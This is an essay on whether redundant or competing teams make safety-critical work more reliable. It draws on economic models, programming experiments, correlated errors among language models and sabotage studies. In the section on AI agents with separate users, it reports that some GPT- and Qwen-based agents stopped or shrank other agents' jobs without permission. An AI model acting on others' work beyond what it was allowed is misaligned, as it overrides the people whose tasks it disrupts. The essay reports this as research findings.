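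Free riding can occur without a bonus, because backup teams share the consequences of a failure. *Redundancy and Reliability* models several people who independently watch a system for errors and all suffer the same punishment if nobody finds one. Each new person makes a disaster less likely if effort stays the same, so the others put in less. Whether the system ends up safer depends on how hard it is to become more careful.

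Suppose that halving one's chance of missing an error always takes the same additional effort, so that going from 20% to 10% takes as much effort as going from 2% to 1%. If a person working alone would choose to miss 1% of errors, two people will each miss 10% and three will each miss about 22%. The chance that everyone misses an error is 1% in each case, so adding people reduces each person's effort without making the system safer. Adding people makes the system safer if each halving is harder than the last, which seems likely for people who are already careful, and less safe if each halving is easier. The model leaves out professional pride and every other reason to be careful except the punishment, so it probably overstates how much good engineers would relax.

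Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux (2024) review five decades of this research in *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* and conclude that either collective rewards or competition can be best, depending on the organization.

### Teams with different aims

Earlier theories of redundant agencies took each agency's behaviour as given. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) let agencies choose their policies or effort. In the model, a political superior decides how many agencies should handle a task, and the agencies' aims may be opposed to the superior's. Ting found that having several agencies can help the superior when their aims differ from the superior's. It helps less if even one agency has aims close to the superior's, and several agencies may then do worse than one, because each can leave the work to the others.

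Suppose the head of a railway wants to replace old signals. A signalling department that wants the same thing will do the work, but if a second department wants it too, each may wait for the other. Now suppose one department would rather spend the money on new trains and the other on stations. Each might agree to replace the signals to keep the other from getting the job and the budget.

This result is uncomfortable for safety work, where staff often do share the organization's stated aim. Two groups of engineers who both want to prevent a meltdown will each be happy to let the other do the checking. By Ting's reasoning, a second team is worth more when the first has a reason to want a different answer, for example because it built the engine it is testing. But a manager can't observe aims directly, and a team that mostly wants a bigger budget will also talk about how much it cares about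 safety.

Ting also found that a superior who can abolish an agency may not need a second one. This works only if the threat of abolition is credible. A city can close its tourist board, but it can't close its only fire brigade unless someone else is ready to put out fires. In safety-critical work, an organization may therefore need a second team to make the threat to the first one credible.

### Measured speed and unmeasured safety

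The contest above rewards a single kind of output, but a team that builds a rocket has to make it safe as well as finish it on time. The organization can easily tell when the rocket was finished, but it may not learn for years whether it was safe. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies workers who have several tasks, some of them hard to measure. One example is home remodelling, where contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and can be very disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that such a bonus would lead the builder to skimp on the care and attention to detail that the homeowner can't measure.

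In one model, people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and will divide it as the employer asks. For example, a team on a fixed salary might work 40 hours a week and spend 10 of them on safety. If the organization starts to pay for speed, the team may work 50 hours, but every hour on safety now costs it money, so it spends all 50 on speed. If the project is worthless without any safety work, the best bonus for speed is zero, even if the team doesn't mind uncertain pay.

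In less extreme cases the best reward depends on how much safety work the extra speed displaces. Let B₁ be the value to the organization of one more unit of speed, B₂ the value of one more unit of safety work, and d the amount of safety work that the team drops for each unit of speed it adds. Ignoring measurement error and dislike of risk, which both reduce the reward further, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula becomes

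best reward per unit of speed = B₁ − d × B₂

Suppose that a unit of speed is worth $10,000 and a unit of safety work $100,000. If each unit of speed displaces a twentieth of a unit of safety work, the organization should pay $5,000 per unit of speed instead of $10,000. If it displaces a tenth, the organization should pay nothing for speed, and if it displaces more, the organization should pay the team to slow down. In a contest that the faster team wins, the reward for each unit of speed is ΔW × g(0), so a larger prize displaces more safety work.

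The effect of rewarding speed depends heavily on d, which can also be negative. For example, a team that keeps its test equipment in good order may work both faster and more safely, in which case a prize for speed makes it safer. An organization that can't measure safety work will also struggle to measure d. But when failure would be catastrophic, B₂ is very large, so even a small positive d is a good reason not to reward speed.

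Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that, in their model, an employer should never make two people jointly responsible for the same task. Anyone whose pay depends on how a task turns out bears some risk, and the employer has to compensate them for it. If two people are responsible for the same task, the employer pays for that risk twice. But the model treats the two people's work as interchangeable, so a second person only adds hours. This leaves out the reasons for having a backup, who might catch the first person's mistakes or succeed where the first person fails. The result therefore gives less support to the Hoover Commission's dislike of duplication than it seems to.

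### Changing the incentives

One remedy that follows from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model is to give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person, with strong rewards, and the tasks that are hard to measure to another, with weak ones. A space agency could have two teams compete to build the more powerful engine and pay a third team a fixed salary to test both engines for safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how freely an employer can divide tasks, since quality and output are not always separable. For example, engineers determine much of an engine's safety while they design it, before anyone tests it.

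Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey mentions Lazear's proposal to separate rivals physically, which makes it harder for them to interfere with each other. This protects a team's equipment from its rival but does nothing about hoarding, and it may make useful conversations rarer. The survey also discusses adding contestants. In a contest among ten teams, a team that damages one rival's work also helps the other eight, so it gains less from sabotage than it would against a single rival. But a team that keeps a discovery to itself puts all nine rivals at a disadvantage, so adding contestants is a poor remedy for hoarding.

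Rewards for sharing are more promising. Suppose that the organization keeps a prize for the better team but also pays each team b for every unit that the two teams produce between them. In the simple model, the choices become

e = ΔW × g(0) + b

s = (ΔW × g(0) − b) / k

The shared bonus raises effort and reduces sabotage. If the organization halves the prize gap to $200,000 and sets b at $5,000, each team supplies 10 units of effort, as before, but no longer has any reason to sabotage the other, however easy sabotage would be. With a slightly larger bonus, the team that found the false readings on the test rig would gain by reporting them. This is close to Rochlin and colleagues' explanation for the lack of sabotage on aircraft carriers, where officers compete for ratings but all benefit when the ship does well.

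To pay this bonus, the organization has to measure what the teams achieve together. If it counts launches but can't measure safety, the bonus will push both teams towards speed. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2010) suggests a simpler policy, in which the owner of a team commits to paying every member the same, so that nobody can get better terms by sabotaging a teammate. But equal pay gives up the extra effort that a prize produces, and it may not end the rivalry, since laboratory experiments have found some sabotage among people on fixed pay who only learn how they rank.

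The organization can also deter sabotage by appointing a referee to look for it. With the original prize, each unit of sabotage is worth $10,000 to the team that commits it, so stopping it completely requires a penalty that, multiplied by the chance of detection, is at least $10,000. The penalty per unit must be $20,000 if the referee detects half of all sabotage, and $1 million if the referee detects only 1%. The larger penalty is two and a half times the prize gap, and in many contests the worst available punishment is to take away the prize. Hoarding is therefore hard to deter unless the referee can detect it more easily, for instance by requiring both teams to hand over their test records every month.

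The referee also has to distinguish sabotage from criticism. A team that points out a real flaw in its rival's design hurts the rival's chances but helps the organization, and the prize gives the team a reason to look for such flaws. It also gives the team a reason to exaggerate them or withhold them until the day of the decision. If the referee punishes every accusation that turns out to be wrong, the teams will report fewer real flaws too.

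## Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

Two teams can fail together even if neither has a reason to hide information from the other or damage its work. Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows why this should happen when some cases are harder than others, but not how often it happens with real people. In the best-known attempt to find out, in the mid-1980s, John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California at Irvine had many students each write a version of the same program.

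### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), report on 27 versions of a program written by students, nine from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine. The students worked alone and were told not to discuss the project. The program, for an imaginary anti-missile system, had to read radar echoes, check them against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given size, and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Before accepting a version, Knight and Leveson ran it on 200 random cases, using different cases for each version so that the test would not remove the same faults from all of them.

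They then ran every program on a million more cases and compared its answers with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million cases equaled about twenty years of use. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on 7 in 10,000 cases, and the worst failed on just under 1%.

Two or more programs would have failed on the same case about 127 times if their failures had been independent, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). They actually did so 1,255 times, and eight programs failed together on two of those cases. The total was about 100 standard deviations above the expected number, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. A program from Irvine failed on all 323 cases where one program from Virginia failed. If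 those two had been independent, they would probably have shared no failures.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Some of the others were ordinary slips, such as typing the wrong variable name. The shared faults were mostly subtler. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but fails with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) that put three points on a straight line. That mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did.

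But a shared mistake doesn't always produce shared failures. The mistake with the cosines made programs fail together on only eight cases, because it affected them in different places. Knight and Leveson also found many joint failures caused by faults with no obvious connection, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs. So an organization can't tell whether two teams will fail together just by checking whether they made the same mistake.

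### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, had helped invent the method of running several versions of a program and taking a vote. He and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, attacked Knight and Leveson's experiment in a series of papers. Knight and Leveson quoted the objections and answered them one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

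Avizienis blamed the results on a "casual programming process" and "classroom programmers", and thought that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. He and Lyu pointed to an experiment at UCLA in which six teams used six programming languages. Of the 82 faults found before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that UCLA had counted identical faults instead of joint failures, and had never tested for independence. They also said that their students' programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Nobody had compared joint failures under a casual process and a rigorous one, so the claim that a stricter process would keep the teams' errors separate remained untested.

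The critics also thought Knight and Leveson's problem was too small for the programs to differ much, since its specification was six pages long and UCLA's was 64. Knight and Leveson answered that UCLA's was longer because it prescribed which algorithms to use. The UCLA researchers conceded in their report that part of their specification had been too detailed and had limited diversity. A manager who wants to compare two teams' results at every stage faces the same difficulty, because the instructions that make the work comparable also make the teams more alike.

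Joseph objected that even when most of the programs are wrong, they do no harm unless they give the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no answer has also failed. Who is right depends on whether the system can stop safely. Swedish State Railways ran two programs to control signals around Gothenburg and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed, which delays trains but doesn't crash them. An aircraft in flight can't stop to resolve a disagreement. The distinction hardly matters in this experiment because each result was a yes or a no, so two programs that got it wrong usually gave the same answer.

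*An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes a later experiment led by NASA, with Kelly on the team. It tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that they did not fail independently. The failure rates Knight and Leveson collected suggest that voting can still help a great deal, and the two never concluded that extra versions are useless.

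| Experiment | Programs | Failures per 10,000 cases, one program | Failures per 10,000 cases, vote among three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 7 | 0.4 |
| NASA and four universities | 20 | 60 | 2 |
| Kelly at UCLA | 18 | 2,700 | 2,000 |

Voting made failures about 18 times rarer in the first experiment and 30 times rarer in the second, but reduced them by only a quarter in the third, where Kelly may have chosen difficult cases. If the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have failed in about one case in a million instead of 40. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence at the failure rates that aviation demands.

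### What the students had in common

The shared faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, even though the universities used different computers and compilers and some of the students were 3,000 miles apart and had never met. The students had the same specification and had taken similar courses. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers. Even the most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at two national laboratories, wrote a program with several faults that others shared.

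Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analysed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would probably not make shared failures much rarer. Shimeall and Leveson studied eight programs and found that extensive testing was also unlikely to detect the faults behind shared failures, perhaps because people who write tests overlook the same things as people who write programs.

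Moving the second team to another building, under another manager, may protect it from pressure, but it will still have the same gaps in its training as the first team and trust the same tools. To get different mistakes, the organization probably has to change how the second team approaches the problem. Few of the experiments with students both varied the approach and measured joint failures, so they provide little evidence of how much this helps. Experiments with AI systems have begun to provide more, since a researcher can now have AI write hundreds of versions of a program for very little money.

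### The same experiment with AI programmers

AI systems now write much of the code at AI companies and do a growing share of the research. A second team there may be another AI model, or a group of people who rely on the same model as the first team.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI agents that write and test software. They combined 23 models, across five agent systems, with three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-case test. On a million random cases, 27 of those 48 programs never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. That looks closer to independence than the students' results did, but the expected figure is high mainly because one program failed more than 10,000 times. The 13 Pascal programs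 had 419 joint failures, when fewer than three were expected.

The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Using different programming languages did little to prevent this. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, and 81 of the pairs failed on exactly the same cases.

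Across every possible group of three programs, a majority vote reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million and the worst from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed the harm done by a single very unreliable program, but the groups that failed at all did so on about 416 cases each, because at least two of their members were wrong on the same cases.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured how much each kind of difference helps. They had 12 models solve 224 programming contest problems in five languages, with three styles of instruction. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given. The next table gives the corresponding percentages for votes among three programs.

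| What varied | Same for all three programs | Different |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 27% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of instruction | 41% | 44% |

Using different models helped most, while asking for an unconventional solution or step-by-step reasoning made little difference. But the most reliable pair of models reached 97%, and the better model in that pair reached 98% alone. Programs that seemed to fail differently often had the same underlying fault. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most contained the same reasoning error.

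### Agreement on wrong answers

Researchers have also compared models on tasks other than programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched about 13% and 33% of the time. The errors of 20 models that rated job applicants' résumés were also correlated.

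When two models were both wrong, they were more likely to agree if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more when wrong, even across companies and architectures. This doesn't mean that better models fail together more often, because they are wrong less often. Models are also more likely to choose some wrong answers than others, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. In programming, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, so it is unclear whether models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

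Newer models still share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so a referee who could recognize the right answer would have gained a lot from having all 15.

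Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in one test failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. A referee choosing among the models' answers could not have helped on those problems. The number of shared failures was more than twice what would be expected from the correlations between pairs of models, so an organization that only checks how often pairs of teams fail together may underestimate how often all of them do.

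In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how one sentence relates to another, for instance whether the first implies the second. Their votes carried about as much information as two independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. By the same measure, the human judges' votes were worth between four and six independent votes, depending on the data. The comparison may favor the humans, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen.

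Choosing models from different companies is a weak safeguard against shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, read models' judgements of true and false claims from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the judgements, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A model from a different family may also be less accurate, which can cancel the benefit of the pairing, as a team may make more mistakes when it uses an unfamiliar method.

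Measuring the differences first may work better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated how differently 38 models produce text by testing how well a program could compress their responses together. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, groups chosen to differ on this measure gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. This improvement is far smaller than independent errors would produce.

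### From programs to safety judgements

All these experiments used problems with known correct answers. An engineer deciding whether a reactor is safe to restart has no such answer to check against, and may be wrong because nobody asked the right question. Nogueira and colleagues regard short, precise programming problems as the best case for independence, and expect less independence on larger, vaguer tasks. This is plausible where teams share the same assumptions, but a vague task also leaves more room for people with different training to disagree. None of these experiments compared, for example, a team of programmers with a team of radar operators. Knight and Leveson also warned that their results apply only to small pieces of a large system, because many faults arise where the pieces connect.

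The experiments also leave out conversation, which Boeing relied on to catch mistakes in its requirements. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to a condition about angles that programmers could reasonably code in two ways, which gave different answers after rounding. The experiment counted one of these as wrong. Engineers who compared their work might have corrected the specification, although Knight and Leveson had already revised it to remove ambiguities before their students began.

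## Rivalry, sabotage and withheld information in experiments

Two teams can correct each other's mistakes only if they judge each other's work honestly, and a prize for the better team gives both a reason to be dishonest. Lazear's model predicts that such a prize increases sabotage as well as effort. This is hard to check in workplaces because people who sabotage a colleague try to hide it, so most of the evidence comes from laboratories, where researchers can record every act.

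### When rivals judge the work

In *Tournaments and Office Politics*, Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2007) had 160 students, in groups of eight, spend 30 minutes printing form letters, addressing envelopes by hand and filling them. Each student then walked round the room, counted the envelopes in each rival's box and rated the quality of one of them. An experimenter and a US Postal Service letter carrier did the same. The carrier had no stake in the result, so comparing the students' assessments with the carrier's showed how fair the students had been.

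Some students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. Others could also win $25 for the best output in the room, as judged only by the experimenter. In a third version, everyone's judgement counted towards the pay and the prize, so students could improve their chances of winning by marking down their rivals.

| Payment | Envelopes finished | Adjusted for quality by the letter carrier | Adjusted for quality by rivals |
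|---|---|---|---|
| $1 per envelope | 13.7 | 11.1 | 11.7 |
| With a $25 prize, experimenter judges | 14.8 | 12.3 | 11.3 |
| With a $25 prize, rivals also judge | 12.3 | 9.6 | 7.6 |

When only the experimenter judged, the prize raised quality-adjusted output by about a tenth, although the statistical evidence for this gain is weak. When rivals also judged, output was 13% lower than with no prize. In nine cases, a student reported that a rival had produced nothing.

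Nobody could destroy an envelope, so the whole drop came from students who did less work or did it more carelessly. Only 60% of students in the third version expected the others to count their envelopes correctly, compared with 88% of all students in the experiment. The drop disappeared once Carpenter and colleagues took this expectation into account. They asked about it after the work, though, so some students may have blamed unfair rivals for their own poor results.

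An organization that chooses the winner of a contest between two teams by having them review each other may therefore get less from the teams than if it had offered no prize. Making the reviews advisory might not be enough to keep them fair. In the second version, the students' judgements affected nobody's pay, but the students still credited each other with about one envelope too few. Even with a neutral judge, the contest was an expensive way to get more work. Each group produced about nine more envelopes, and each extra envelope cost nearly $3.70.

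### Larger prizes

*Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) tested the effect of larger prizes on 336 students in Germany. In each group of four, one student acted as the manager and set the prizes, and the other three chose how much effort and sabotage to pay for. Each unit of sabotage reduced both rivals' output by one unit. The same groups played 30 rounds.

Both effort and sabotage rose with the gap between the winner's prize and the losers', as Lazear had predicted, but less steeply than his theory implied. When the gap widened by 50 cents, each worker supplied about 11 more units of effort and 4 more units of sabotage. Since each worker had two rivals, each lost about 8 units to the extra sabotage. The wider gap therefore raised output by only 3 units per worker, compared with the 12.5 that the theory predicted.

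In the basic version, the instructions called effort and sabotage A and B. When the instructions called them work and sabotage, average sabotage fell from 9.5 units to 7.1. Allowing all four members of a group to send each other messages reduced average sabotage to 4.4 and more than doubled output. Many of these groups settled on equal pay, and their managers chose it 60% of the time, compared with 29% in groups without messages. Paying everyone more, with the same gap between prizes, increased effort but had no effect on sabotage.

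The benefit of messages disappeared in the last round, when the students had no more rounds to play together. Two teams that expect to share a building for ten years might restrain themselves because they have a future together, but that restraint may disappear near the end of a contest if the loser will be dismissed.

In an earlier experiment, Harbring and Irlenbusch varied the number of contestants and found almost no effect on sabotage. Sabotage in that experiment hurt every rival at once, as Chowdhury and Gürtler point out, so the result does not apply to sabotage aimed at a single rival. But it is a further reason to doubt that adding teams would reduce hoarding, which also hurts every rival.

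### Sabotage for rank alone

A manager might try to avoid sabotage by paying everyone the same and only telling them how they rank. Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, tested this with 585 students in France and found that rivalry made them work harder even though rank didn't affect their pay. In each of ten two-minute rounds, students in groups of three could decode numbers into letters or read a magazine, and they earned one euro either way. Students who learned their rank averaged 28.8 correct answers per round, compared with 23.2 for those who didn't. Rounds in which a student did nothing fell from 8% to less than 1%.

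In another version, students could pay five cents to take one answer off someone else's score. In an average round, 7% of them did so, and 35% did at least once in the ten rounds. When the computer also displayed a gold medal for the best student and a donkey's hat for the worst, those figures rose to 14% and 51%. Saboteurs mostly targeted whoever ranked just above them, and they sabotaged students from their own school less.

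Without the medals and hats, the chance to sabotage reduced the average final score to 25.1, eliminating about two thirds of the gain from ranking. Sabotage removed only 0.4 answers per round. The other 3.3 answers were lost because students produced less, perhaps partly because they didn't want to work in such a hostile group. In the envelope experiment, output also fell mainly because participants were discouraged. If the same is true of rival engineering teams, a manager who counts only the acts of sabotage will underestimate how much output the rivalry loses.

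Charness and colleagues also let some students buy false improvements to their own scores, and 35% did so at least once. This hardly affected how much real work they did. But inflated scores may be more worrying for safety than sabotage, because a team that exaggerates its own test results can mislead the referee without tampering with its rival's work.

### Which results repeat

Chowdhury and Gürtler found broad agreement that contestants sabotage more when prizes are larger and mostly target the strongest rivals. In one experiment with three contestants, whoever was ahead before the final round attracted the most sabotage. Contestants who expected this put in less effort early on to avoid taking the lead. Hiding the interim scores restored their early effort.

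Outside the laboratory, nearly all the evidence on sabotage comes from sport. When Spanish football began awarding three points for a win instead of two, teams fielded more attackers but also more defenders, and they committed more fouls. Carpenter and colleagues note no net change in scoring. After a 2009 rule change in judo let each fighter commit one defensive offence without penalty, offences became more common.

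These athletes had far more at stake than students working on envelopes, so sabotage isn't limited to trivial stakes. But unlike judo opponents, two teams of engineers in the same organization are supposed to want the same rocket to fly, and that shared goal may restrain them in ways that can't be observed in sport.

### When more rivals help

There is also good evidence for contests, mainly from programming. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) analysed 9,661 contests on TopCoder, a website where skilled programmers compete to write algorithms. The contests covered only 645 problems, because the site often ran several on the same problem at once with different numbers of contestants. This let the researchers compare small and large contests without differences in problem difficulty affecting the comparison.

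Typical scores fell as the number of rivals rose, presumably because each contestant had less chance of winning and so less reason to try. But a larger contest is also more likely to include one exceptionally good attempt. The two effects were similar in size, and the type of problem determined which was larger. The loss of effort was larger when a problem belonged to a single field with established methods. When a problem combined several fields and nobody knew which approach would work, adding rivals discouraged contestants less and produced a better winning solution.

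In 1418, the office building Florence's cathedral held a contest of the second kind, inviting anyone to propose a way to build its enormous dome. The office received more than a dozen designs, deliberated for over a year and chose one by Filippo Brunelleschi, a goldsmith and clockmaker.

The TopCoder results support holding a contest early in a project, while the best approach is unknown, but give reason for caution about holding one for routine work. Safety-critical organizations do a lot of both kinds of work. However, the study compared smaller contests with larger ones and did not compare one team with two. It also had an objective score for every program, and a referee often has no such score.

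### Sharing during the contest or afterwards

An organization that runs a contest also has to decide when rivals may see each other's work. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *'Open' Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*, tested this in a two-week TopCoder contest on a problem in computational biology. Their working paper reports 733 participants. According to Joho the Blog's *[berkman] Karim Lakhani on disclosure policies and innovation* (2014), notes on a talk by Lakhani, the researchers matched participants by skill and randomly assigned them to groups with different rules. One rule let participants read each other's solutions during the contest, while another made them wait until it was over.

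When participants had to wait until the contest ended to share solutions, more of them entered, worked harder and tried a wider variety of approaches, but they spent much of that effort on approaches that weren't very good. When they could share during the contest, many people, including some who were not actively competing, read large numbers of rivals' solutions. Boudreau and Lakhani found that scores then rose smoothly and eventually clustered near the maximum, but that participants tried fewer approaches. Early sharing is probably better when someone already has a workable solution, and late sharing when nobody does.

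A backup design needs to differ from the main one even when a workable solution exists, which is a reason for teams not to share their designs. They could still share warnings about hazards, since a team can report a faulty test rig without revealing how its own engine works. The experiment didn't test sharing warnings but not designs. It also didn't measure whether participants would hoard information, because the organizers decided what they could see.

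### From half an hour to a career

None of these experiments recorded whether people withheld useful knowledge from a rival. Researchers have mostly had to study this by asking people about it. Anderson, Ronning and colleagues (2007) held group discussions with 51 early- and mid-career scientists for *The Perverse Effects of Competition on Scientists' Work and Relationships*. The scientists described people who shared less information about their methods, interfered with the review of rivals' papers, and made it hard for others to use their published work.

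These scientists discussed competition for jobs and funding that can last for decades, which no laboratory can reproduce. But their discussions can't show how common the behaviour is, or whether competition causes it, because there was no comparison group of scientists with less to compete for. People also remember a rival's bad behaviour better than their own, and one good story in a group tends to prompt another.

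Sabotage could be more or less common in real careers than in the experiments. A promotion is worth much more than $25, and Charness and colleagues argue that people who sabotage for tiny stakes would probably do more of it for large ones. But the French students could sabotage strangers for a few cents, and their victims never learned who had done it, whereas an engineer who tampers with a colleague's test could lose their career. The fact that a third of the students sabotaged a rival is therefore not a reliable guide to how many engineers would. The effects of larger prizes and of the fear of sabotage seem more likely to carry over, since each appeared in more than one setting.

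These experiments provide the least evidence about disasters, because the worst that could happen in them was a low score or a smaller payment. Most engineers would presumably find it much harder to hide a flaw that could kill someone than to undercount envelopes. But an engineer who delays a warning may not think of it as hiding anything, particularly if the flaw is uncertain and the contest is about to end.

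### AI agents with separate users

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports experiments on AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. It compared a single agent that served every user with a team in which each user had a separate agent and the agents could message each other. The 77 scenarios covered four settings, in which users shared a computing budget, a queue for adding code to a project before a deadline, a fully booked clinic, or a group order or booking. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's Claude models, as a percentage of the best possible result.

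| Setting | Opus 5, one shared agent | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, one shared agent | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Code queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In the group orders and bookings, separate agents met a user's special request about half as often as a shared agent did.

Several agents depended on one resource, and none of them was in charge of it. This was closer to unowned overlap than to a backup or a contest, because the agents had different tasks and no prize for beating each other. As teams sharing the computing budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the proportion of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. This looks like diffusion of responsibility, although the larger teams also faced different scenarios.

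Some agents also damaged each other's work. Those based on OpenAI's GPT models and Alibaba's Qwen stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually had better overall results than runs of the same scenario without it, the reverse of what happened with the students. This may be because the computing budget was too small to run every job, so stopping one left more for the others.

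Many failures that looked like hoarding had other causes. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams at the clinic failed an urgent patient whose details had arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. In the group orders and bookings, a user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it. When Paliskara and colleagues repeated the failed Opus 5 runs and made agents read their messages first, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% when they repeated the runs unchanged.

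Appointing an agent to lead the team also helped with the computing budget. When the lead was told to put the most valuable jobs first, teams with four or eight users did better than a single shared agent. Paliskara and colleagues caution that agents that meet by chance in a shared workspace may have no such lead. An organization that deliberately gives two teams the same task can appoint a lead from the start.

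## When two people check the same thing

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, nuclear facilities in the United States rushed to add guards, and experts urged Congress to support adding more. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make a facility less secure. His reasons apply wherever several people watch for the same danger.

One way redundancy can backfire is common-mode failure, where an added part creates a new way for everything to fail at once. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) explains Sagan's example of an aircraft. Extra engines make it less likely that all of them will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and bring the aircraft down. Similarly, a single guard who secretly works for the attackers can defeat the whole force. If one guard in 100 is a traitor, a force of five has a 5% chance of including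 one or more, and a force of 20 has an 18% chance.

Sagan also expected diffusion of responsibility among the guards, which he called social shirking. NASA's Genesis spacecraft may be an example. It crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. Don Norman, a psychologist who writes about design, suspects in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to catch the problem. This is a guess, because if the reviewers all trusted the same drawing, a smaller group would have missed it too.

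Overcompensation means taking more risk because a backup exists. Norman's example is a machine with a detector that warns operators when the machine reaches a limit. If engineers add a second detector, operators become willing to run the machine past the first detector's warning.

Matthew Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other's performance. He added that a facility that expands its force in a hurry may overwork its current guards, or hire new ones with less training and weaker background checks. He pointed out that extra guards may still help, as Sagan acknowledged, but that a facility has to think carefully about how many it needs.

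Whether extra guards help depends largely on how fast shirking grows. In Sagan's illustration, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compared this with versions in which each additional guard lowers effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

| Guards | Each loses 15 points per extra guard | Each loses 15% per extra guard | Each loses 5% per extra guard |
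|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, the force is strongest with two guards and useless with six. Bunn found the middle version more plausible, because many facilities employ large numbers of guards and the people who run them evidently don't think six are worthless. But neither Bunn nor Sagan had data on the real rate of shirking.

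Adding guards can also make each one more effective. Guards at some American power plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned, and Bunn expected a stronger force to be more willing to fight. A larger force also has enough people to keep two present whenever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. A traitor is a serious problem in a force of five guards facing three attackers, but probably not in a force of 20.

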